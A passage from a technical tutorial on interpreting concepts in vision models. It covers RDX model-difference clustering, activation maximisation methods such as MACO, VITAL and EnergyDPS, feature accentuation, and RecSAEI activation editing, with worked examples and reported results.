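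Spectral clustering treats the images as points in a network and the affinities as the strengths of the links between them. It divides the network into clusters of reasonably balanced size while keeping the total strength of the links it cuts as low as possible. To produce five grids, RDX makes six clusters and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains images that the two models arrange alike. In each remaining cluster, it finds the image with the strongest links to its neighbours and shows that image and those neighbours in a 3 by 3 grid.

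For the handwritten digits, the grids showed 3s, 5s and 8s written in similar styles, which the weaker version grouped together and the stronger one separated. When the comparison was reversed, the grids showed difficult 3s and 5s that only the stronger version grouped correctly.

RDX is useful when you don't yet know where two models differ, while RSVC starts from a particular concept. But RDX produces only groups of images, with no direction or activation score. Studying a group with the other methods would first require fitting a direction to it, for example by training a concept activation vector on its images.

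### How well RDX recovers differences

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on differences they had created. In one test, they used a bird classifier that describes each photograph by scores for 112 named concepts, and removed the score for spotted wings. RDX found groups that mixed spotted and unspotted wings in the altered version, and groups with mostly spotted wings in the original. A factorisation gave indistinguishable grids unrelated to spots.

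Another measure is the binary success rate, the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer together in the intended model than in the other. A grid of nine images has 72 ordered pairs, so if 60 are closer in the intended model, the rate is 0.83. In a comparison between an ordinary digit classifier and one trained to treat 3s and 5s as the same digit, RDX scored between 0.80 and 0.97, depending on the direction of the comparison and how distance was measured. It also consistently outperformed SAEs, factorisation, principal component analysis and k-means in the other experiments.

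This advantage is limited evidence for RDX, because the success rate measures almost exactly what RDX searches for. The researchers also chose γ by its effect on the success rate in one comparison from each group of experiments. They warn that two methods can have the same success rate but produce explanations that focus on very different things, and they recommend checking the images as well. The experiments with known differences are therefore stronger evidence for RDX than the success rate.

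Some differences between two models disappear when one model's activations are stretched or recombined linearly. Before RDX compares the models, an optional step finds the linear transformation that makes them as similar as possible. When RDX compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on nature photographs, a group of maples in autumn colours appeared only without this step. Both models could represent the group, but they arranged it differently. Differences that remain after the step are more likely to be fundamental, although several transformations may work equally well and lead to different explanations.

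### Limits and later work

RDX is fast on small collections. It took 33 seconds on 5,000 bird photographs, compared with about 20 hours for RSVC to compare two ResNets on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. But RDX's memory use grows with the square of the number of images. At four bytes per number, one distance matrix takes up 100 megabytes for 5,000 images and 10 gigabytes for 50,000. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not test RDX on collections larger than about 5,000 images.

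Mugisha and Irakiza (2026), in *Representational Difference Distillation*, reduce this problem by processing the ranks a few rows at a time. This saves memory, but comparing every pair still takes a lot of computation, and they did not measure the extra time. Each image can also be compared with a random sample of the others instead of all of them. Mugisha and Irakiza applied their version to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

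Small grids are also poorly suited to concepts that vary by degree. In a set of shapes that change gradually from squares to circles, the score for a roundness concept would rise a little at each step. RDX has to show the concept as separate groups, such as nearly square and nearly round, with arbitrary boundaries between them. Sampling images across the range of scores would work better, but computing those scores requires a direction.

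It is also unclear how much the differences RDX finds matter for a task. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP and its fine-tuned version to identify four species of maple, with accuracies of 75.2% and 79.6%. Only the fine-tuned model clearly separated a group of red maples from a group of silver maples, but both classifiers did reasonably well on those images, so the difference may not have mattered. On another group, mostly young silver maples near rocks and water, the fine-tuned model's classifier was right for eight of the nine images and CLIP's for four. That difference looks more consequential, but nine images are very few. On crows and ravens, the two accuracies were almost equal (79.0% and 78.7%), yet RDX still found differences, including a group of footprints specific to CLIP.

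Mugisha and Irakiza trained a small network to imitate a larger one and used RDX to focus the training on images that the two arranged differently. If those differences were especially important for classification, this focus might improve the small network's accuracy. The network reached 75.58% accuracy, compared with 75.45% using an existing method without RDX. They trained each version only once and consider the two methods equally good.

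## Generating an image that activates the concept

Activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation, makes a new image instead of searching for existing photographs. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the concept's activation score. If a direction responds to branches, the generated image need not include a bird, even if every photograph of branches has one. The plain version of the method produces noise, and every remedy adds assumptions about what images should look like.

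### Gradient ascent on the pixels

For an image x, let f(x) be the layer's activation vector and v the concept's direction. The score is s(x) = v · f(x), and activation maximisation looks for the image with the highest score by repeating one small step:

x ← x + η ∇s(x)

Here ∇s(x) is the same pixel gradient that some heat maps use, and η is the step size.

The user has to decide where to measure the score. Raising it at a single position produces a small patch of the preferred pattern, while raising the average over all positions tends to fill the picture with copies. With an SAE, if the direction is inactive on the starting noise, the ReLU makes the gradient zero and the image doesn't change. Optimising the value before the ReLU solves this, as does starting from an image on which the direction is already active.

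A dot product also doesn't penalise unrelated content. With the stripes direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activations (3, 0, 4) and (3, 20, 4) both score 5, although the second is mostly unrelated to stripes. Their cosine similarities are 1 and 0.24. Maximising cosine similarity alone could produce an image with very faint stripes, so multiplying the two measures is a reasonable compromise.

### Why the plain version produces noise

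Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in *Feature Visualization* that optimising an image without further constraints fills it with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the network strongly. Longer optimisation reveals some of what a neuron detects, but the patterns still dominate. They resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

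The number of pixels helps explain this. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If raising or lowering each value by 0.01 adds 0.00001 to the score, all the changes together add about 1.5, even though nobody would notice any one of them. The network's structure also contributes, because layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the optimiser copies into the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand the effect.

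### Penalties, transformations and Fourier space

One remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) from the score:

x* = argmax [s(x) − λR(x)]

Total variation, a common choice for R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both suppress real edges along with the noise, which is a particular problem for concepts such as fine stripes.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. A recognisable object still activates the concept after these changes, but a noise pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels does not. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop off the padding.

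Researchers also change how the program represents the image. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones a few pixels wide. In photographs, the coarse waves are much stronger. The program optimises the waves instead of the pixels and scales them so that each step favours the coarse ones. It treats colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together.

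In principle, the Fourier version of gradient ascent changes only the route to a maximum, not the maxima themselves. But a network's score has many local maxima, and a different route can end at a different one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the main effect was to speed up the ascent or to reach a different maximum. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that the Fourier version is just faster. With the other remedies turned off, however, the Fourier version also seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

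### The diversity term

A single optimised image has the same weakness as a grid of nine zebras. In one example in *Feature Visualization*, the image for a neuron shows the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that curve downwards. A viewer would probably name the neuron "dog heads".

To find other forms, the program optimises several images at once and rewards them for being different. It first computes a Gram matrix G for each image at one layer:

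G(i, j) = Σ over positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

The matrix records which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image this happens. The program then flattens each matrix into a vector and adds this term to the objective:

C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), over all ordered pairs of different images a and b

Four identical images form 12 ordered pairs, each with a cosine of 1, so C is −12. If the images activate entirely different combinations of channels, C rises to 0.

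For the supposed dog-head neuron, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. In a later layer, using the term showed that a neuron responds to several kinds of ball.

Optimising the images to differ from one another can also add things unrelated to the concept. Eyes sometimes appear for no apparent reason, and the images of balls do not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Clusters of photographs divide the forms more naturally. A form that appears only in the generated images therefore needs checking, for example by looking for photographs of it and computing their scores.

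### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

The Fourier version works on older networks such as VGG16 but often fails on deeper ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the fine waves were, on average, much stronger in images optimised for a vision transformer's classes than in photographs. In their experience, adding more transformations did not help.

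Their method, MACO, stops the optimiser from strengthening those waves at all. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimiser can still change what matters most to a viewer. MACO still transforms the image by adding noise and taking random crops of about a quarter of it. It also averages the pixel gradients over the whole run and makes regions with small gradients transparent, which hides areas that had little effect on the score.

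Fel and colleagues tested whether six other classifiers recognised the class in each generated image. For images made with a ResNet, they recognised the class in 82–97% of the MACO images and 20–64% of the Fourier images. In a test with 174 people, MACO images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate an output neuron more. Showing Fourier images was not reliably better than showing no image.

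Making the images look more like photographs lowers their class score. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops, the score in one transformer rose from about 5 to 8, and when they also removed the noise, it rose to nearly 12, but the images looked less like photographs. The scores don't show which of these settings gives the most accurate picture of the concept.

Fixed magnitudes can also distort some concepts. Regular fine stripes concentrate their strength in a few frequencies, so an image with average magnitudes can contain them only in part of the picture. Motion blur would be even harder to show, because the fine waves would have to stay at their normal strength. For a CRAFT concept, MACO optimises the image to match the concept's direction, and Fel and colleagues show the result next to the real crops with the highest coefficients. This layout is sensible for any generated image,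 because readers can use the crops to check whether the concept ever looks like that in photographs.

### Different processing and the limits of a maximum

An image that looks natural and has a high score may still activate the concept through earlier activations unlike those that photographs produce. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on InceptionV1 with images generated by the 2017 method for the network's output classes. At each layer, they measured how closely the activations for a generated image of a class, such as cat, matched those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

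The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a generated cat was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza was. It rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a cat can have unusual colours and still be a cat, but differences in the middle layers matter more because those layers include detectors for parts of objects. The result covers only one network, one method and output classes, so it doesn't show that every method has this problem, but it is a reason to repeat the check for a new method.

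Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing the highest-scoring image helps very little in predicting how other images score, unless one already knows a lot about the function that scores them. They assume that a viewer has the highest- and lowest-scoring images and their scores, and wants to predict the score of a new image. If scores range from 0 to 10, always guessing 5 is wrong by at most 5. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting from the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly telling whether a new image scores closer to the top or the bottom of the range. The same holds for functions that only ever increase or are made of straight pieces.

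One concept might respond only to zebras, while another responds to anything striped but most strongly to zebras. Their best images could be identical, yet a striped deckchair would score near zero on the first and high on the second. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that generated images are usually uninformative. It also covers only the two extreme images, and a varied set of images with their scores contains more information.

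### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stop maximising the score. Their method generates an image whose activations, layer by layer, have the same distribution as those of real images that express the concept:

1. Collect reference images. For a concept inside the network, these are the 50 crops with the highest scores, at most one per photograph.
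2. Record every channel's activations for each reference image in several layers.
3. Sort each channel's values from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists across the reference images.
4. Sort the generated image's values in the same way, and compare each one with the average value of the same rank.
5. Adjust the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference, and repeat steps 4 and 5.

For example, a channel with four positions might have activations (0, 4, 1, 3) on one reference image and (2, 0, 6, 0) on another. The sorted lists are (0, 1, 3, 4) and (0, 0, 2, 6), which average to (0, 0.5, 2.5, 5). The table compares these target values with a generated image's activations.

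| Position | Generated image | Rank | Target | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The mean squared difference is 0.125. If the image repeated the strongest pattern everywhere, its activations would be (5, 5, 5, 5) and the difference would be about 12.9. Ordinary activation maximisation would score the repeated version higher because its average activation is higher.

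Sorting discards the positions, which gives the optimiser the flexibility to place a pattern anywhere. This also explains some of the failures that Görgün and colleagues report. People struggled to recognise objects whose parts need a particular arrangement, such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and the face of a Persian cat had an unrealistic structure.

#### Removing what the reference images share by accident

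Matching activations would also copy irrelevant background, such as the grass behind the animals in the reference images. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the concept, which it calculates with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used for the filtered heat maps described earlier. In one example, a channel that responds to the background is strongly active in an image chosen for a neuron that detects ears. The channel has low relevance to that neuron, so VITAL leaves the background out of the generated image.

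For a direction that combines several channels, VITAL has to choose where relevance starts, because no single neuron represents the concept. In each reference image, it finds the position whose activation vector has the highest cosine similarity with the direction. It then sets each channel's starting relevance at that position to the channel's entry in the direction. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. For a ResNet50's rabbit class, this produced separate images for CRAFT concepts that Görgün and colleagues labelled as the face, ears, fur, grass and a surface.

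The generated images depend heavily on the reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 pictures from outside the class to the reference set, the share of generated images that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 47%. The network under study still assigned almost all of them to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal the problem. VITAL can be seen as a summary of the reference images, filtered by relevance. Generated images were originally attractive because they did not depend on what photographs happen to contain, and VITAL gives up part of that advantage.

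#### Speed and test results

VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and 2 to 3 minutes to generate an image for an intermediate neuron. At 2.5 minutes per image, visualising every direction in a dictionary of 49,152 would take 85 days on one machine, so VITAL suits a short list of concepts.

The table shows how often CLIP picked a generated image's intended class from 1,000 options. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of real images' activations, does not work on the transformer.

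| Network under study | Photographs | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69% | 67% | 30% | 13% | 7% |
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 64% | – | 7% | 3% |
| DenseNet121 | 71% | 59% | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| ViT-L-32 | 66% | 56% | – | 18% | 10% |

MACO does much worse here than in its own evaluation. The ResNet50 itself classified only 29% of the MACO images as the class they were made for. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and judges, so it is hard to say how good MACO is in general. VITAL's lead is probably too large for differences in settings alone to explain.

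Class images are also an easier case than concepts, because the references are photographs of a labelled object. For 90 intermediate neurons in a ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. A VITAL image scored higher than one of these photographs about 56% of the time, a Fourier image 31% and a MACO image 26%. Fourier and MACO did worse than VITAL even though they try to maximise the score and VITAL does not. For CRAFT directions, Görgün and colleagues give examples but no measurements.

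Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to complete three tasks. In the first, they rated from 1 to 5 how well an image matched a class name. In the second, they rated how well the image for an intermediate neuron matched real crops that activate it. In both tasks, VITAL received far more ratings of 4 and 5 than the other methods. The second task favours VITAL because it generates its images to match such crops.

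The third task is the most informative, because participants saw only a generated image and had to describe it in their own words. A language model measured how close each description was to the class name, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. At the 5th percentile, VITAL's images scored about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

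A second study, with 42 people, used the prediction task from the MACO evaluation. For nine intermediate neurons, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The gap is much smaller than in the ratings, which suggests that people can get useful information from images they find ugly. The section on viewers' predictions covers how well generated images do against real photographs in this task.

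### Letting a generator supply the realism

An older way to get realistic pictures is to search only among the outputs of an image generator. A generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z) that looks more or less like a photograph, and the program searches for the z that maximises s(G(z)).

A learned generator may add content that has nothing to do with the concept. A generator trained on photographs of birds rarely produces a beak without a head. If the concept responds only to beaks, the generated image will probably still show a whole bird, and the viewer must again guess which part matters. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raise this problem, as do Fel and colleagues, whose method, MACO, avoids learned generators because of it.

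Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, search for a text prompt instead. They use a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the prompt. DiffExplainer optimises several vectors in place of words, while DEXTER looks for actual words. Both can work well for a classifier's output, which usually has a name. A concept inside the network may not have one, and the search can find only images that some prompt would produce.

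In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried DEXTER and DiffExplainer on SAE directions in DINOv3. For one direction that seemed to represent a wing-like pattern, DEXTER's best image scored 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer's images scored high but were often hard to interpret. These results come from the developers of a competing method, and the DEXTER comparison covers only one direction.

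In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues generated four images for one direction, while also rewarding them to different degrees for matching a fixed text prompt. The concept's score stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content of the images changed drastically. A high score therefore does not show that the concept produced what is in the picture. A useful check is to run the generator from the same starting noise with the concept's influence turned off. Anything that appears in both versions probably came from the generator.

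### EnergyDPS: tilting the distribution of natural images

Zhou and colleagues argue that the best picture of a concept is a distribution of images rather than a single one. They start with p(x), which says how common each image is among natural images, and ask how it should change to favour images that express the concept. A hard threshold keeps the images with scores above m and discards the rest. Their alternative requires only that the average score be at least m. Among the distributions that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solution is a tilted distribution:

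q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

A larger β shifts more probability towards images with high scores. Consider three images with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and scores 0, 1 and 2. With β = 2, their weights are 0.9, 0.09 × e² ≈ 0.67 and 0.01 × e⁴ ≈ 0.55. Dividing each weight by their total gives the third row of the table.

| Rule | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
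| Threshold 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Tilt, β = 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Tilt, β = 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| Tilt, β = 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 |

The table illustrates two of their criticisms of thresholds. High scores are rare, so most images that pass a threshold pass it only narrowly. With a threshold of 0.5, the image that scores 1 gets 90% of the weight. Small changes to a threshold can also have large effects. Raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 removes that image completely, while a small increase in β shifts the weights only slightly.

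Zhou and colleagues extend the criticism to grids of top-activating images, where the score of the last image included acts as the threshold. A finite probe set adds a further bias, because the same few extreme images repeatedly score highest. The second point is more convincing for an ordinary grid. A grid of nine images is filled from the highest score down, so it does not fill up with images that barely pass the threshold, and extending it to ten adds one image without changing the others.

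Their third argument is that tilting stays closer to natural images at the same average score. The threshold of 0.5 and the tilt with β = 2.4 both average 1.1, but the KL divergence from p is 2.30 for the threshold and 1.51 for the tilt. The tilt stays closer by giving 29% of its weight to an image with a score of zero. Such images would help a viewer see how often the concept is absent, but they would be confusing in a grid meant to show the concept, so in practice β has to be large.

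#### Sampling with a diffusion model

Nobody can list all natural images, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model in place of p. At each step, the model removes a little noise and estimates what the finished image will look like. EnergyDPS computes the concept's score for that estimate and nudges the noisy image in the direction that would raise the score. The method requires no extra training and no prompt, and it works with any score that has a gradient.

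The nudges only approximate the tilted distribution, since the exact correction at each step is too hard to compute. In the DINOv3 experiments, Zhou and colleagues also switch off the nudges once the score passes a set limit. This prevents extreme scores, but the samples then follow the tilted distribution less closely.

The method was tested on a convolutional version of DINOv3, using directions from a transcoder, a variant of an SAE. The score was a weighted average of the activation map's maximum (30%) and its mean (70%). For 100 randomly chosen directions with high activations, each method was adjusted to reach a similar score, and two automatic tools measured image quality.

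| Method | Average activation score | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM estimate how good an image looks without any information about the concept, so a diffusion model trained on photographs should score well on them whether or not its images explain anything. Viewers' ratings are more relevant. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but the people differed widely in how much higher they rated it. One person's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02.

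The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS, but raters can agree and still be wrong. They will give four pictures of a bird the same description even if the direction responds to twigs. The study did not include real top-activating images, so we cannot tell from it whether the generated images are better than the usual grid.

The objection against generative priors still applies to EnergyDPS. Avoiding prompts removes one source of unrelated content, but the diffusion model still fills in everything the score does not determine. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the vision model uses. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation. It seems most useful for producing a second picture to view beside a MACO image, in which less of the realism comes from outside the vision model.

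### Several forms and mixed concepts

A single run of MACO gives one image, so it shows at most a few forms of the concept. Different starting points can produce other forms, which is why the clustering method for facets described earlier starts from the average of each cluster's photographs. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argue in *Diverse feature visualizations* that methods based on different starting points or random sampling underestimate this variety, even for neurons in fairly early layers.

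VITAL averages activations over its reference images, so a mixed set would produce a target that fits none of them. If a wheel detector has a value of 0 in cat pictures and 4 in car pictures, the target for an even mixture is 2. Görgün and colleagues therefore divide 1,000 high-scoring crops into clusters and generate an image from 50 crops in each. One ResNet50 channel gave separate images of burritos and a dog's body, and another gave mattresses and racing cars. MACO's single images for these channels were hard to interpret.

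With EnergyDPS, each new sample of starting noise gives a different image, so the images should vary without a special term to encourage it. Finding rare forms of the concept still takes many samples. If one form makes up 20% of the tilted distribution, a set of four images has a 41% chance of missing it.

If an image combines two things, such as dog fur wrapped like a burrito, the concept could respond to either one or only to both together. Optimising the image for an SAE direction instead of a single channel can help. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) compared the two in Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose internal layers also represent visual properties. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, even though the image activated it strongly, with a score of 14.3 compared with the usual 3 to 5. Many SAE directions gave clearer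 images, such as a human figure or a rose. The images were judged by eye, and both methods produced noise unless the optimisation started from an image made by strengthening the concept inside the generator.

A generated image can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in photographs. The photographs that most activated one SAE direction had no object or texture in common, so a viewer could easily have called the direction polysemantic. The optimised images showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Szokalski and Modrzejewski then looked at the photographs again and found that they were all composed along the same diagonal.

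## Changing the strength of a concept and looking at the result

Photographs and heat maps can't separate two properties that always occur together. If every striped animal in a probe set is orange and every plain one is grey, a larger grid of images doesn't help, because the set contains no grey striped animals or plain orange ones.

An intervention raises or lowers the strength of a concept while changing as little else as possible, then shows the result. If the concept represents stripes, raising it in a photograph of a tiger should make the stripes bolder without making the fur more orange. One way to do this is to edit the photograph until the concept's score rises. Another is to edit the model's activations, then decode them into an image or have a language model describe them.

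### Exaggerating a concept in a photograph

Feature accentuation, which Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Feature Accentuation*, is activation maximisation that starts from a photograph instead of noise. For a photograph x₀, it looks for the image x that maximises

s(τ(x)) − λ‖f_ℓ(τ(x)) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖

Here, s is the concept's score, τ is a random crop with a little added noise, and f_ℓ gives the activations of an early layer. The first term raises the score, and the second keeps the edited image close to the photograph. Each step averages the result over 16 random crops.

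The penalty uses an early layer because differences in pixel values are a poor measure of visible change. For example, one grey image might have the value 100 at every pixel, another 104, and a third stripes that alternate between the two. With N pixels, the two plain images are 4√N apart, but the striped one is only about 2.8√N from each of them, even though stripes are easier to see than a uniform change in brightness. A pixel penalty is therefore low for faint patterns, and the optimiser spreads them over the background. Early layers contain edge detectors that respond to such stripes, so a penalty there discourages them. Many visible differences have little effect on late layers, so a penalty there allows distortions.

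If λ is very small, the whole picture changes, and if it is very large, there is no visible change. Hamblin and colleagues found that the useful range of λ differs between models but hardly at all between photographs, so searching for it once per model and layer is usually enough.

An accentuated image can show something that was not in the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues edited a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", one of the classes that the network ranked least likely for that photograph, and the image still changed substantially. A photograph that already shows the concept at full strength barely changes when edited towards it.

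Their remedy is to display the edit only where an attribution map shows that the concept was present. As with other heat maps, many photographs have to share one scale, so the user picks two percentiles of the map's values across all of them. The edit is invisible where the value is below the lower percentile, fully visible where it is above the upper one, and partly transparent in between. For a concept in a convolutional layer, the activation map can serve as the mask.

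Accentuation with the mask can help explain a network's mistakes. A network classified a barber shop as a truck, and the edited image suggested that it had treated a wrinkled curtain as the truck's side. In an archery photograph classified as a chainsaw, the arrows' orange tips resembled the handle and their grey shafts resembled the blade.

### Tests of accentuated images

Geirhos and colleagues showed that images generated from noise can activate a class through unusual intermediate activations. Hamblin and colleagues repeated that check on 1,751 accentuated images from 50 classes. With a moderate λ, the images' activations correlated better with those of other photographs of the class than the photographs' activations did with one another. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the network already classified every photograph correctly, and each was edited towards its own class.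 The results might be much worse for images edited towards a different class, such as the iguana edited towards a school bus.

They also tested whether the images help people explain unusual activations. For each of 50 neurons in InceptionV1, they chose an image that activated the neuron strongly but differed from the neuron's top example in how it activated the rest of the layer. Participants then saw two new images similar to the chosen one and guessed which activated the neuron. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the top example and 58.4% with the accentuated image. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 points, so the results are weak evidence that accentuation helps more than the top example. All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

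*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, 2025) tests edited photographs on monkeys. The photographs are edited by accentuation, in steps along a direction in a network that predicts the activity of a site in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain. The paper compares a ResNet-50 with a version of it that resists adversarial changes. Both predicted responses to ordinary photographs almost equally well, but the robust version's edited images controlled the monkey's neurons precisely, and the standard version's controlled them far less precisely. An edit can therefore raise a score in one network through changes that have little effect on another visual system.

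### RecSAEI: editing activations and decoding them

Gu and colleagues' Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI) changes the concept inside the model and turns the result into a picture. This requires a representation autoencoder, which combines a fixed vision encoder with a decoder trained to rebuild photographs from the encoder's patch vectors. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) showed that such decoders work well with encoders that were not trained for reconstruction, such as DINOv2. RecSAEI uses an improved version from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026).

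The procedure for an SAE direction w is:

1. Encode a photograph and record the concept's score z at each patch in the second-last layer.
2. Rank the patches by score and select the smallest set that holds at least 80% of the total, with a minimum of four patches.
3. Replace the vector h of each selected patch with h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.
4. Run the remaining layer of the encoder and decode the patch vectors into an image.
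5. Repeat this for several values of γ and compare the images.

Setting γ to 0 removes the concept, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. For example, if the stripes direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), a patch with the vector (3, 2, 4) has a score of 5. Removing the concept changes the vector to (0, 2, 0), and doubling it gives (6, 2, 8). The second channel stays at 2 because the second component of the stripes direction is 0.

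The formula adds only the change in the concept to the original vector. Decoding the SAE's reconstruction would be simpler, but reconstruction errors could alter the image in other ways.

The 80% rule limits the edit to places where the concept is strong. If seven patches score 10, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the first three hold 20 of the 25 points, or exactly 80%. The minimum then adds the fourth patch, and the other three stay unchanged.

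The baseline for an edited image is the image decoded without an edit (γ = 1), not the original photograph. The decoder itself loses some detail, and a viewer comparing against the photograph could mistake that loss for an effect of the concept.

In one example, the top and bottom images suggested that a direction responded to pale tail feathers, but the birds also differed in pose, tail prominence and whether they were flying. Raising the direction turned the tail bright white, which suggests that it responds to colour. Raising another direction added green herbs to three different photographs. This agreement matters because a single edited image might show a quirk of that photograph.

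An SAE uses separate weights to detect a concept and to write it back, so the effect of adding a concept's direction may not match the images that activate it. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, a post about SAE directions in CLIP, reports that the effect and the activating images agree for many directions. If they disagree, the edited image shows what adding the direction does, but the activating images are the better guide to when the model detects the concept.

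### Reaching a [CLS] concept through the patches

The decoder accepts only patch vectors, so changing the final [CLS] vector would have no effect on the picture. Gu and colleagues instead look for patch concepts that influence the [CLS] concept, and edit those:

1. Compute the gradient of the [CLS] concept's score with respect to each patch vector.
2. Select the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the total gradient size.
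3. For each patch direction, take the dot product with the gradient. This is the direction's sensitivity, which says how much a small step along it would change the [CLS] score.
4. Multiply the sensitivity by the direction's activation at each selected patch, and add up the absolute values.
5. Keep the directions with the highest totals, such as the top 128, and combine them in proportion to their sensitivities.
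6. Move the selected patch vectors along the combined direction, run the last layer and decode the image.

Multiplying the sensitivity by the activation ensures that the edit uses properties already in the photograph. At a single patch, a direction with a sensitivity of 0.02 and an activation of 50 contributes 1, while one with a sensitivity of 0.1 and an activation of 0 contributes 0. When Gu and colleagues ranked directions by sensitivity alone, 96% of the 128 they selected were inactive in the selected patches. Strong edits along those directions were also less stable.

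Following the gradient directly works badly, although it would be simpler. Gu and colleagues compared the two methods using edits 3% as long as all the patch vectors combined. They measured the [CLS] score inside the model, then again after decoding the image and re-encoding it.

| Edit | Change inside the model | Change after decoding and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | +342.5 | −18.5 |
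| Along 256 patch directions | +99.8 | +33.9 |

The gradient edit raised the concept's score the most inside the model, but the decoded image showed the concept less than the unedited image did. It also caused large changes in lighting and colour. The edit along patch directions raised the score less, but the increase remained after decoding. In one series of images, this edit gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

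Gu and colleagues break down three [CLS] concepts in detail. In all three, the most influential patch direction was the same "Elsewhere" direction, a type that is active around an object rather than on it. Changing that direction alone altered almost the entire image.

### How much the edited images add to photographs

To measure whether the edited images help, Gu and colleagues gave an explanation of a patch concept to GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images. They then showed it two new photographs and asked which had the higher score for that concept. The two photographs were similar overall but differed strongly in that score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For each combination of dataset and encoder, they tested 1,000 concepts with five pairs of photographs each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for NABirds, a collection of bird photographs,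 and for ImageNet.

| Explanation | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
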